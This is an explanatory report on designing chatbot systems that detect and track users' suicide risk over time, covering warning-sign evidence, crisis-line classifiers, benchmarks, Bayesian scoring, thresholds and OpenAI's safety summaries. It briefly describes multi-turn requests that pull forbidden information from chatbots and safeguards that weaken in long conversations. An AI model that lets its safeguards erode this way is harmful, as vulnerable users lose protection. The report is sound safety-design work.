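Warning signs indicate that a person's risk of suicide is higher over the next minutes, hours or days, whereas risk factors indicate who is more likely to die by suicide over years. In 2003, a panel of experts convened by the American Association of Suicidology drew up a list of ten warning signs, with the mnemonic IS PATH WARM: ideation, substance abuse, purposelessness, anxiety, feeling trapped, hopelessness, withdrawal, anger, recklessness and mood changes. The evidence for the list was mostly clinical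 experience, case reports and investigations after deaths. The panel regarded it as preliminary, though The Hospitalist reported it as the first evidence-based list of its kind.

Bagge and colleagues later tested most of it. They interviewed 349 adults in hospital, on average within four days of a suicide attempt, and compared each person's six hours before the attempt with the same six hours the day before. Talking or writing about suicide or death was much more common before the attempt (27% against 6%). So were drinking alcohol (25% against 11%) and painful events involving another person, such as a break-up (39% against 15%). The strongest sign was putting one's affairs in order (10% against 1%), but the numbers are so small that its true strength is very uncertain.

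Feelings changed less, because they were already bad. On a scale from 0 to 5, the sense of being a burden rose from 3.0 to 3.8, and the sense of having no reason to live rose from 3.2 to 4.2. A clinician who saw only the 3.2 would have been worried but could not have known that the next day would be worse.

In *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025) studied deaths instead, using 269,374 evaluations of patients in the US veterans' health service, 144 of which were followed by a suicide within 30 days. After adjustment for everything else in the evaluation, suicidal ideation was associated with about three times the rate of suicide in those 30 days, direct preparations and seeking access to lethal means with about twice the rate, and anxiety with 1.8 times the rate.

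Both studies support ideation and anxiety as warning signs, and the interviews give good support for purposelessness. The evidence on substance abuse is mixed. Alcohol use stood out before attempts, but substance abuse in general did not predict deaths among the veterans. Hopelessness and feeling trapped were both worse before attempts, but added no information beyond the other signs. After adjustment, withdrawal did not predict deaths within 30 days, and recklessness predicted them only over a full year. Hostility rose before attempts, yet veterans whose evaluation recorded anger had about half the suicide rate of the others, possibly because many were getting treatment for post-traumatic stress. "Mood changes" is too vague to test as worded.

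A sign that no longer predicts risk after adjustment for other factors can still be useful to a chatbot. Hopelessness may add nothing when a clinician already knows that the patient is suicidal, but a chatbot often doesn't know that, and a hopeless remark may be its only clue. Kleiman and colleagues found that hopelessness, loneliness and feeling like a burden rose and fell with suicidal thoughts but did not predict how those thoughts would change over the next few hours, so these signs are better for detecting current suicidal thoughts than for forecasting later ones.

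The base-rate problem also applies to the warning signs. Together, the nine strongest signs in the study of attempts identified 69% of the six-hour periods before an attempt and wrongly flagged 23% of the comparison periods. Bagge and colleagues report a PPV of 74%, but half of the periods in their study ended in an attempt. If only one in a hundred periods ended in an attempt, the PPV would be about 3%.

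### What a text conversation can show

The next table applies this evidence to what people write. The research comes from interviews, surveys and medical records, so even the well-supported signals are untested in chat. "Consensus" marks signs that clinicians commonly use but that little research supports.

| Signal | How it might appear in text | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive thoughts becoming active | "I wish I wouldn't wake up" becomes "I keep thinking about killing myself" | Ideation predicts suicide within 30 days (Saulnier and colleagues), but many people skip stages (Bryan and colleagues) | Research for ideation; consensus for the step up |
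| Intent | "I'm going to do it tonight" | Suicidal statements were four times as common before an attempt (Bagge and colleagues) | Research |
| Preparation | Settling debts, arranging care for a child or pet | Strong in both studies, but rare and often innocent | Research |
| Goodbyes | Thanking the chatbot "for everything", drafting farewell letters | Not studied separately from other suicidal statements | Consensus |
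| Feeling like a burden | "They'd manage better without me" | Rose before attempts; tracks current thoughts | Research |
| Agitation | "I can't sit still, I can't stand this" | Anxiety predicted deaths; fear rose before attempts | Research |
| Loss of a reason for living | "There's nothing keeping me here now" | Rose before attempts | Research |
| A quarrel, a break-up or drinking | "She's left. I'm on my second bottle" | Both more common before attempts | Research |
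| Sudden calm | Weeks of distress, then "It's fine, I've sorted it out" | One small interview study, mostly pointing the other way | Consensus |
| Falling risk | New plans, "I feel better", contact with friends | No protective factor predicted fewer deaths | Untested |

Detecting preparation for suicide takes more than one question. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 29% of the participants with suicidal thoughts who said they had never made a plan had taken preparatory steps. A chatbot that asks only "Do you have a plan?" may get an honest "no" from someone who has already started preparing.

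Clinicians sometimes warn that a suicidal person who suddenly seems calm may have decided to die. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, researchers interviewed 15 people who had attempted suicide. Eleven recalled feeling anxious, sad and stressed after deciding to make the attempt, and only two recalled relief. The study is too small to settle whether the warning is right, and calm before a death might differ from calm before an attempt that someone survives. But most people who say they feel better presumably do, so a system that treated every recovery as a danger sign would penalize users for improving. When a change is unexplained, the system has reason to ask what happened.

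A tracker has to be able to lower its risk estimate, but signs of falling risk have the weakest evidence. The veterans' evaluations listed 14 protective factors, including social support and hope for the future, and none of them predicted a lower rate of suicide after adjustment. Clinicians had recorded each factor as present or absent on a single day, so the study doesn't show whether gaining hope lowers risk. The absence of suicidal talk or behavior is no better as a sign of falling risk. *Exploring the Objective Signs of Imminent Suicide Risk in Psychiatric In-patients* examined 18 deaths and found that 11 of the patients had said and done nothing suicidal in their last two weeks.

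Every message has a timestamp, but the hour alone is weak evidence of danger. In *Suicidality and mood*, a study of an online sample, thoughts of self-harm were strongest late at night and in the early morning. But only 14% of the attempts studied by Bagge and colleagues took place between midnight and six, compared with 37% in the evening. A message at three in the morning may mean that someone isn't sleeping, which is worth asking about.

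### What follows for a tracker

Recent change should count for more than a running total, because a total can only go up. For example, one user might have written about once a week for six months that life isn't worth living. Another has never said so until this evening, when he writes that his partner has left, he's been drinking and he sees no reason to go on. The first user has the higher total and probably the higher baseline, and she needs help, but it is the second user's state that has changed tonight. Comparing people with their own usual level shows this change, but it requires enough history to know what is usual, and a new user has none.

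Statements should count for less as they age, some faster than others. Based on the averages that Coppersmith and colleagues found, a statement of intent is a poor guide to the person's intent by the next morning, while a wish to die is still informative for most of a day. Preparations don't lose relevance in this way, since a letter that someone has written still exists. A past attempt should remain part of the person's baseline.

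As a statement about suicidal thoughts gets older, the system should become less certain whether it still holds. If a woman writes on Sunday night that she intends to kill herself and on Monday asks for a soup recipe, her intent may well have passed, but the request doesn't show that it has. The system should gradually move its risk estimate back towards her baseline, which it has reason to raise after Sunday's message, and it should still find out how she is.

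A single check at the start of a long session may be out of date by the end, since suicidal intent can rise within two or three hours of desire. *The Brief Suicide Cognitions Scale* suggests that hour-to-hour swings in suicidal thoughts are one reason one-off screening predicts so poorly. The system needs to check again when the conversation changes, for instance after news of a break-up.

Researchers sent these surveys on a schedule, but a chatbot receives messages only when people choose to write, which affects every signal in the table. Someone who opens a companion app only when miserable will look constantly in crisis, and someone who uses an assistant only for coursework may look fine throughout a terrible month. A sudden run of dark messages can mean that the person is getting worse or that they have just begun to confide in the chatbot, and the text may not show which.

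## Detect the change from text alone

Crisis-line counsellors have to judge within a single conversation whether a suicidal person is getting better or worse, usually without seeing them. To find out whether the lines help, researchers have compared people's state at the start and end of a contact. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) found that suicidal callers to American telephone lines were less suicidal by the end of the call. Gould and colleagues (2021) asked users of the national Lifeline's chat service whether they thought the chat had helped. In *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) used people's ratings of themselves before and after chatting with a Dutch suicide helpline, and trained a model to predict the outcome from the text. The model linked better scores to counsellors who gave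 encouragement and showed involvement, and worse scores to stock replies.

Improvement during a contact doesn't prove the counsellor caused it. People tend to contact a crisis line at a bad moment, and suicidal thoughts often ease within a few hours anyway.

Counsellors record less in their daily work than these researchers did. At SafeUT, a crisis chat app based in Utah, they choose one rating for the whole conversation: low risk, moderate risk, high risk or emergency referral. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found no assessment of suicide risk at all in over half of crisis calls. A model trained on one rating per conversation can learn to recognise a worrying conversation, but the rating doesn't show at what point the conversation became worrying.

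### Models trained on real conversations

Broadbent and colleagues trained a language model on 5,992 SafeUT conversations from 2020 and 2021. Two other studies used Hebrew chats from Sahar, an Israeli crisis line run by volunteers. Grimland, Benatov and colleagues looked for any suicidal thoughts in about 17,600 chats (*Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, 2024). Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues used 3,309 chats with suicidal users to try to identify those in immediate danger (*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, 2025).

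Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, analyzed single messages that patients sent to Cerebral, an American online mental health provider. They tested their system in live use on 102,471 messages. Besides self-harm risk, the system screened for domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else.

| Study | What the model had to find | Source of the label | Sensitivity | PPV |
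|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and colleagues | Conversations above low risk (15%) | Counsellor's rating | 62% | 60% |
| Grimland and colleagues | Chats with suicidal thoughts (18%) | Volunteer's tag | 78% | 69% |
| Levi-Belz and colleagues | Imminent risk among suicidal users (9%) | Decision to involve police or child protection | 49% | 47% |
| Swaminathan and colleagues | Messages suggesting a crisis (0.5%) | Crisis specialist's review | 98% | 66% |

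All four labels record what staff thought at the time. None of the studies checked who later attempted suicide or died, so a high score means the model agrees with the staff, including when the staff are wrong.

Broadbent and colleagues had four reviewers reread the 65 test conversations on which the model and the counsellor disagreed. The model had rated 32 of these lower than the counsellor did, and the reviewers sided with the model on 15 of them. Of the 33 that it had rated higher, 20 contained some discussion of suicide. The reviewers didn't reread the conversations on which the model and counsellor agreed, so we don't know how often both were wrong.

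The SafeUT model's input also included the counsellors' messages, so it may have learned partly to detect when a counsellor was worried, for example when they started asking about safety or mentioned a crisis team. A chatbot has no second person's assessment to use, because it writes the other half of the conversation itself.

Detecting suicidal thoughts seems easier than telling who is in immediate danger. Grimland and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.92 on the first task, while Levi-Belz and colleagues reached only 0.69 on the second. Part of that gap comes from the method, since Levi-Belz and colleagues used a simpler model that counts words and phrases from a list. But a word-list model in the Grimland study reached 0.77 at detecting suicidal thoughts, so the difference in task probably explains some of the gap too.

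Talk of a specific plan with intent was the strongest sign of imminent risk at Sahar. This is partly circular, because such talk usually leads volunteers to consult a supervisor, who may then involve the police. Depressive symptoms, emotional pain and feeling like a burden pointed towards the less urgent group, but everyone in that group was also suicidal, so these signs are not reassuring.

None of the three crisis-line studies reports how accurate an alert would have been halfway through a conversation, which is the information needed to judge a tracker. Broadbent and colleagues did plot predicted risk message by message for three conversations. It jumped when a client wrote that they wanted to kill themselves, rose when a distressed client stopped answering, and fell when the talk became casual.

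In the Sahar chats, hopeless language was associated with suicidal thoughts in the first fifth of the chat, and talk of a plan was associated with imminent risk in the first quarter. Mentions of self-harm became a sign of imminent risk only towards the middle. These results cover types of wording and don't test alerts, but they suggest that checking only the opening messages would miss some of the evidence.

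The Cerebral study gives the clearest evidence on timing because its system ran live. A script checked for new messages every ten minutes, and the typical crisis message reached a specialist within 8 to 13 minutes, down from more than nine hours before the system was introduced. The PPV of 66% is plausible despite a base rate of 0.5%, because many messages to a clinic are about appointments or medication, and a filter of 275 words and phrases removed nine in ten messages before the model scored them. The sensitivity is less certain, since the researchers counted an unflagged crisis message as a miss only if staff found it some other way.

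The same team's earlier test was much harder. About half of its messages came from patients in the week before a recorded crisis, and the model wrongly flagged 88% of the non-crisis messages. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that messages sent shortly before a crisis are harder to tell apart from crisis messages. If so, a detector is least able to show a change in the days before a crisis, when tracking matters most.

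### Following emotion through a conversation

In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked emotion through 2,478 conversations at Crisis Text Line, an American text service. The texters all identified themselves as Black in an optional survey afterwards, and volunteers had tagged the conversations as about grief. A small language model assigned one of 37 emotions to each message, and the researchers grouped the emotions into negative, neutral and positive.

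Excluding neutral and very short openers, 91% of the conversations began with a negative emotion and 71% ended with a positive one. After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84% of the time. The conversations divided almost evenly among five patterns, including early recovery, late recovery and no recovery, so a tracker would have no typical curve to compare a user against.

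The 71% probably overstates how many people recovered. Many people end a conversation by thanking the counsellor, and the study counted gratitude as a positive emotion. People who left mid-crisis were presumably also less likely to fill in the survey used to select the sample.

Texters' distress rose slightly, on average, after a volunteer asked a question. Gong and colleagues think this may be because questions invite people to say more. People may therefore send some darker messages after being asked how they are, and a tracker shouldn't count these as proof that they are getting worse. The study measured emotion, not suicide risk, and grief can be very painful without being dangerous.

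### Finding the message where risk appears

In *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) introduced CRADLE-Dialogue, a benchmark that tests whether models can detect when risk appears. GPT-5 wrote its 600 conversations from Reddit posts, with settings such as a therapy session, a doctor's surgery or an online forum. Each conversation has about 15 messages. Four mental health professionals labelled the conversations message by message for suicidal ideation (passive or active), self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse, and marked each crisis as ongoing or past.

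The test uses what Byun and colleagues call the Alert–Confirm protocol, which goes through a conversation one user message at a time:

1. The model receives the new message, the conversation so far and the labels it has already given.
2. If the message is the first hint of a possible crisis, the correct label is an Alert, marked as ongoing or past. An Alert doesn't name the type of crisis, because early hints are often too vague.
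3. When a message first makes the type of crisis explicit, the correct label is a Confirm, which names the type and marks it as ongoing or past.
4. Later messages about the same crisis get no label. A different type of crisis, or a move from passive to active ideation, counts as new.

Suppose a man writes that he can't face another night of these thoughts. That message is an Alert. When asked what he means, he says he wishes he were dead, which confirms ongoing passive ideation. If he later says he intends to kill himself this weekend, that confirms ongoing active ideation.

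The protocol covers only part of what a tracker has to do. It labels first appearances, so a model gets no credit for noticing that someone has improved. Its "passive" category includes both wishing not to wake up and thinking about killing oneself without any intent to act, so the protocol doesn't record a move from the first to the second, which is one of the signals in the previous section's table.

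Byun and colleagues score the models with F1, which combines precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity) in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the clinicians gave 12 labels and a model gave 10, of which 6 matched, the model's precision would be 60%, its recall 50% and its F1 about 55%. F1 ignores messages that both the clinicians and the model left unlabelled, so a model can't score well by never flagging anything. The results below use micro F1, which pools all types of label before the calculation and so gives more weight to the common ones.

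The paper's abstract gives the models' scores as between the mid-40s and the high 60s, but its results table has lower figures for finding the exact message, from 31% for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 57% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 49%. The range was 54% to 70% when a model only had to give the right labels somewhere in the conversation. Single posts are easier still, and the best models reached about 85% on *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of Reddit posts. All of these models date from 2025, and the companies have since released stronger ones.

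Claude's precision on exact messages works out to about 52%, and it would be lower in ordinary use, because nearly three quarters of the test conversations contained a crisis. Other models made more one-sided errors. Qwen2.5-72B flagged about a quarter of the messages that the clinicians had left unlabelled, while Qwen3-14B raised few false alarms but missed 442 of the 713 labels.

Still, the low scores partly reflect a strict rule that counts a label one message late as both a miss and a false alarm, even though a delay that short will do little harm in most conversations. The clinicians also disagreed about which message was the first worrying one. When two of them labelled the same conversations, their F1 against each other for ongoing Alerts was between 32% and 59%, and Claude's F1 against the final labels was 49%. A model that picks a different message from the final label is therefore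 not clearly wrong.

A more serious limitation is that the conversations in CRADLE-Dialogue are artificial, so scores on it may not carry over to real users. When Gong and colleagues had other language models write crisis chats, the invented texters moved from negative to positive emotion less often than real ones.

### How detectors go wrong

"If I lose one more game I'm going to kill myself" is usually harmless despite its alarming words, while "I'm logging off for good on Friday" could be a goodbye even though it contains none. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of message in Chinese group chats about suicide, where 37.6% of the high-risk excerpts contained only indirect or coded language. Word lists handle such messages poorly. Cerebral's filter discarded some crisis messages because they used phrases missing from its list, such as "tired of being alive".

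Surrounding messages should help with both figures of speech and coded language, but when Wang and colleagues removed them, GPT-5's F1 fell only from 72% to 69%, and a few models did slightly better. Context clearly matters in particular cases, but these results don't support the paper's claim that it is essential.

Fiction is harder to interpret. "Help me write the letter my character leaves for his sister" could come from a novelist or from someone drafting their own letter. CRADLE-Dialogue tells models to ignore hypothetical remarks and other people's experiences. That keeps the labels clean, but the test can't show whether a model would notice a person presenting their own situation as fiction.

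Verb tense can also mislead a detector. "I was going to do it last night" is in the past tense but describes a present danger, while "I wanted to die all through school" may refer to something long over. In one CRADLE-Dialogue conversation, a user in a continuing abusive relationship wrote "He was abusing me", and all six models shown labelled the abuse as past. All six also missed the hint of an earlier crisis when another user announced being 100 days clean.

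People sometimes take back what they have said, for example by saying "Forget it, I was being dramatic." That may be true, or they may be embarrassed or afraid that the chatbot will contact someone. None of these studies tested how well models handle such denials, but one of the SafeUT conversations suggests that models could underestimate the risk. The predicted risk fell as the client moved on to casual talk, although the counsellor still rated the conversation as higher risk.

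Dialect also causes errors. A user from Yorkshire who writes "I'm done in" is probably just tired. Gong and colleagues describe a message in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. The texter said they felt alone and that hardly anyone but their son understood, and the model labelled the message hopeful because it mentioned the son. Gong and colleagues warn that the model's labels for such messages are probably unreliable, but estimate that only about 6% of the texts were mainly in this variety.

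Most of these systems were also built for one language and one group of users. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* covers German chats with people aged 14 to 25, and the Sahar models were trained only on Hebrew. Broadbent and colleagues had no demographic data, so they couldn't check whether their model worked equally well for everyone. Cerebral's system did as well with patients aged 18 to 21 as with patients overall, but that result is based on about 40 crisis messages.

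### What a tracker can take from text

Detectors are most reliable when someone says outright that they are suicidal. On CRADLE-Dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had F1 scores of 72% to 75% for ongoing active ideation, compared with 37% to 49% for ongoing Alerts. A tracker can therefore treat a clear statement of intent as strong evidence and a hint as a reason to ask. For each disclosure, the detector can pass on the type, whether it seems ongoing, and the user's exact words, so the system or a human reviewer can reread them later.

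A detector can't estimate how likely a person is to self-harm, because none of these studies followed people after the conversation. When someone is hiding their thoughts, or sends a run of dark messages with no clear cause, asking them directly is likely to help more than a better classifier would.

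## Keep a record across messages and set the alert threshold

A detector assesses one message at a time. To follow someone over weeks, a system also needs a risk record, which stores what they said earlier, and an alert threshold, which is the level of estimated risk at which the system starts to act differently. The record has to keep enough history to reveal a slow decline, but not so much, or for so long, that the system goes on treating people as suicidal after they have recovered.

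### Four designs

| Design | What it keeps | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify each message alone | Nothing | Any meaning that depends on earlier messages | One cheap check per message |
| Reread the whole conversation | The transcript | Earlier conversations | Computing, which grows steeply with length |
| Keep a running score | A few numbers | The reasons behind the score | Little computing, but difficult calibration |
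| Keep a short written record | Dated notes | Whatever the notes omit or get wrong | Stored sensitive data |

Classifiers that work on short texts can be small and fast. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes an open-source one that scored an F1 of 99% on 1,200 synthetic examples and caught about 89% of a smaller set of indirect and coded examples. Its developers plan to add support for longer conversations. Without that support, a classifier could detect little risk in the request for cat-feeding instructions from the earlier example.

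Scoring each exchange separately can still work well on average. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the safety of chatbots' replies one exchange at a time, and the averages closely tracked the ratings of whole conversations. The paper acknowledges that this method can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones. Rescoring every exchange together with everything before it would fix that, but it would require many more long and expensive model calls. Rereading the full conversation at each new message means processing 5,050 messages instead of 100 in a 100-message conversation.

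In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company Sword Health, tested a classifier that rereads all the earlier turns with each new message. It looks for a risk of self-harm or of harm to others, and builds on an approach from *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026). In 400 simulated conversations, it flagged 92% of those that psychologists considered unsafe and 15% of those they considered safe. Accuracy didn't fall in longer conversations, though only 47 had 19 turns or more. The system carried nothing over from one conversation to the next.

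A running score avoids rereading earlier messages. The eRisk contest gives systems people's Reddit discussions in order, and the systems must decide when, if ever, to flag someone as depressed. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes an entry that converts each of the person's posts to numbers and keeps a running average, so the thousandth post takes no more work to process than the tenth. But the thousandth post makes up only a thousandth of the average. That may be acceptable for depression, which typically lasts for weeks or months, but a year of ordinary messages could hide a crisis that happens tonight. Chiu's alert rule partly makes up for this by also using the latest change in the score and its highest value so far.

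Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a running score to detect users who obtain forbidden information through a series of harmless-looking requests. The score rises when the conversation drifts from its opening topic, when the chatbot has disclosed more sensitive details, and when the chatbot refuses less often. Tracking refusals could also help with self-harm, since weakening safeguards are a known danger of long conversations. Topic drift is less suitable, because a student who moves from homework to loneliness may be doing something healthy. Mishra and colleagues also found that in one existing dataset every dangerous conversation had three user messages and every safe one had a single message, so a program that only counted messages would classify them all correctly. A self-harm tracker could learn a similar shortcut, because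 depressed people in Chiu's data wrote about 2.6 times as much as the others.

A written record keeps the reasons for concern as well as its level. It can hold the person's own words, as in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022), where the system keeps an updated queue of the riskiest posts. A model can instead write a summary, which is shorter but may introduce mistakes. The designs combine well. For instance, a system can reread today's conversation alongside short notes on earlier ones.

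### Working out a running estimate

Bayes' rule, which gave the PPV of a single test earlier, also works for a series of cues:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × …

Each LR is the likelihood ratio of one cue, comparing people who currently have active suicidal thoughts with people who don't. The formula is valid only if the cues are independent of each other within each group.

To return to the woman with the cat, using invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that she is having active suicidal thoughts before she writes anything notable. She then says that her family would manage better without her, that she has stopped making plans beyond the end of the month, and that she wants to leave her sister instructions for the cat. If each cue has a likelihood ratio of 3, each one triples the odds, first to 3 to 99, then 9 to 99, then 27 to 99. The probability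 rises from 1% to 2.9%, 8.3% and finally 27 ÷ (27 + 99), or about 21%.

So three weak cues have raised the chance that she is having active suicidal thoughts from very low to 21%. About four in five people who wrote these things would not be having such thoughts, but the chance is easily high enough to justify asking her.

The answer depends heavily on the prior chance. If it were 0.15%, the same three cues would raise it to only 4%. If it were 10%, as it might be on an app for people with depression, they would raise it to 75%. A company that copies its thresholds from a therapy app to a general assistant will therefore get very different results, even with the same detector.

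The likelihood ratios are uncertain too, because nobody has measured them in chat. The interviews by Bagge and colleagues imply ratios of 2 to 5 for drinking, painful events involving another person, and talk of suicide. But those ratios compare people with themselves a day earlier, when most were already in a bad state.

Her answer to a direct question can go into the same formula. Suppose that 80% of people with active suicidal thoughts would say yes when asked, and that 4% of the others would also say yes, perhaps because they misunderstood. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 4, or 20, and raises the estimate from 21% to about 85%. A no has a ratio of 20 ÷ 96, or about 0.2, and lowers the estimate from 21% to about 5%. Either answer gives the system more information than several further hints would.

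### Why repetition must not count each time

People in distress repeat themselves. If a man writes "I'm so tired of everything" on ten evenings, and the system multiplies the odds of risk by 3 each time, a prior of 1% becomes 71% after five evenings and 99.8% after ten, though he may only be exhausted by his job.

Each repetition of a complaint needs its own ratio, not the one used for the first mention. This ratio compares how often people with and without suicidal thoughts repeat the complaint once they have made it. If 90% of those with suicidal thoughts repeat it and 80% of those without them do, the ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, and the repetition adds almost no evidence.

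Detections can cluster strongly. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft looked for worrying behaviour by chatbots, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging users to become attached. When their detector found one of these behaviours in a reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to find the same behaviour in the next reply. They studied chatbots' behaviour rather than users', in conversations with people whose chats showed signs of delusion, but users' complaints are probably at least as repetitive.

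Different cues can also overlap. Feeling like a burden and having no plans for next month often go together, whatever their cause, so the 21% in the worked case is probably too high, even if each ratio is right on its own. If the woman's second remark had a ratio of only 1.5 given the first, her estimate would be 12%.

Developers can count each type of complaint once per episode and add to the score only when something changes, such as when "I'm tired" becomes "I don't want to be here". They can also limit how much related cues can add to the score in total. They should then check the scores against real conversations, because a score of 21% is useful as a probability only if about 21% of the people who receive it are having suicidal thoughts.

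### Letting old evidence fade

Since suicidal states can change within hours, older cues should count for less. This is easier to calculate with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log odds now = baseline log odds + sum of (weight × log LR)

weight = 0.5^(age of the cue ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of one day, a cue has its full effect at first, half after a day and a quarter after two. If the woman wrote all three remarks this evening and then nothing else relevant, the estimate for her would fall from 21% to 5% tomorrow evening and to about 2% the evening after. Halving a cue's effect each day is a rule of thumb. A more exact model would estimate how likely people are to enter and leave a suicidal state in each hour, but researchers would need much better data to build one.

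Different statements need different half-lives. Stated intent needs a shorter half-life than a wish to die, and the effect of a farewell letter on the risk estimate shouldn't fade at all. If the system also raises the baseline after a serious disclosure, the estimate will settle at, say, 3% instead of returning to 1%.

A risk estimate can fall over time even if nothing has improved, so the record should distinguish concerns that have only aged from those the person has addressed, for example by saying that they told their brother and have an appointment on Tuesday.

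### How false alerts pile up

A false alert rate that looks tiny for one message can be large for a conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in 100 messages is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ = 39%

If errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags about one in 200 harmless messages has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 300 messages. Adam Raine was allegedly having that many chats a day by April 2025. To keep the chance at 1% over 100 messages, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless message in 10,000.

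The system that Areias and colleagues tested left 96% of safe turns unflagged but only 85% of safe conversations, because each turn adds a chance of a false alarm. The extra chances also help detection, since the system caught 57% of unsafe turns but 92% of unsafe conversations. In more than a third of the unsafe conversations, though, it raised the alarm at least one turn later than the psychologists did. All its false alarms concerned harm to others rather than self-harm. That is encouraging, but the users were simulated and may be easier to assess than real ones.

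Real errors are rarely independent. The conversations in that study averaged about 14 turns. Even if only half of these were the user's, independent errors on 4% of turns would have flagged about a quarter of the safe conversations, but only 15% were flagged. When errors cluster, fewer people get false alerts, but each of them gets more. For example, if false alerts came in runs of five, the 0.5% detector would affect only about 10% of 100-message conversations. But a novelist working on a sad chapter might see the same hotline number five times in an evening.

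Clustering also makes it less effective to wait for several warnings before acting, a popular remedy. The system in *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (2023) raised an alarm only when enough of its past predictions had exceeded 0.7. Chiu required three high readings in a row. If errors were independent, that should have removed almost all the false positives, but among the 159 people without depression in Chiu's validation data, false positives fell only from 17 to 16. Nine of the 159 had scores above 0.90 throughout. Chiu found that some of the people wrongly flagged were writing with empathy about other people's depression, and waiting longer would not have distinguished them from people who had it.

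Waiting for more evidence also delays help for people who need it. Waiting may be reasonable when someone has only hinted at self-harm, but a single clear statement that they intend to kill themselves tonight should trigger a response immediately, whatever the running score.

### Checking twice

In two-stage checking, a lightweight filter reads every message and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough model. The filter should pass on any message that might indicate self-harm risk, and the second model should reject jokes, figures of speech and accounts of the distant past.

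On a set of single messages, Areias and colleagues found that adding the second check raised specificity from 90.0% to 98.4% and lowered sensitivity from 88.8% to 87.7%. At a base rate of 1%, that would raise the PPV from about 8% to 36%, with roughly one more case in a hundred missed.

Adding a lightweight first stage mainly saves computing. On a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, Akpinar and colleagues used one to avoid 97.1% of the calls to the more compute-intensive second-stage model. On their own labelled test data, the two stages together had a precision of 86% and a recall of 76%, compared with 80% and 78% for the second-stage model alone.

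The second model can only remove flags, so it can't catch anything the filter misses. If both models learned from similar examples, they may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Where to set the levels

The right threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If H is the harm of acting when there was no need, and B is the benefit of acting when there was, acting is worthwhile when the estimated probability is above

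H ÷ (H + B)

If the benefit of asking someone who needs the question is 20 times the annoyance of asking someone who doesn't, the system should ask whenever it estimates more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) that the person needs it. The eRisk contest treats a false alert as 0.13 times as bad as a missed case, which implies a threshold of about 11%, ignoring its penalty for delay. More intrusive actions do more harm when they aren't needed, so they require higher thresholds. Contacting other people also raises questions of consent that this calculation leaves out.

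A system also needs separate levels for raising and lowering an alert. Suppose it raises the alert at 20% and lowers it as soon as the estimate drops below that. The woman's 21% could fall to 18% after a cheerful message and rise to 22% after the next one, and the chatbot would keep switching between concern and small talk. If the system lowers the alert only below 5%, the alert lasts for about a day under the fading rule above, or until she gives the system a reason to lower it. But false alerts also last longer, so an alert should trigger only measures that do little harm, such as rereading earlier messages and checking replies more strictly.

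Outsiders usually can't tell whether a system that sends no alerts has a high threshold or a poor detector. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported in October 2026 that explicit talk of suicidal thoughts had triggered no alerts to parents on more than a dozen linked accounts, which either explanation could account for.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries in ChatGPT, which are short factual notes about earlier statements that may matter in "rare, high-risk situations", currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT is meant to use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It can then respond more carefully, for example by calming the conversation, refusing dangerous details or suggesting a safer alternative. Mental health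 experts helped decide when ChatGPT should create a summary and how long it should take that summary into account. OpenAI says it keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but doesn't specify how long.

In OpenAI's own tests on difficult simulated cases, training the model to use context within one chat improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, where the summaries matter, safe responses improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time.

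The post doesn't give the absolute rates, but the reported gains limit what they could have been. If 50% is a relative improvement, the earlier model responded safely in at most two thirds of the tests, since a higher rate would have risen past 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the earlier model responded safely in at most half. ChatGPT had therefore been failing at least a third of these tests, and by the same reasoning at least 28% of those that ran across conversations. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these figures are little evidence of how ChatGPT performs in ordinary use. It could still fail these tests anywhere from almost never to quite often.

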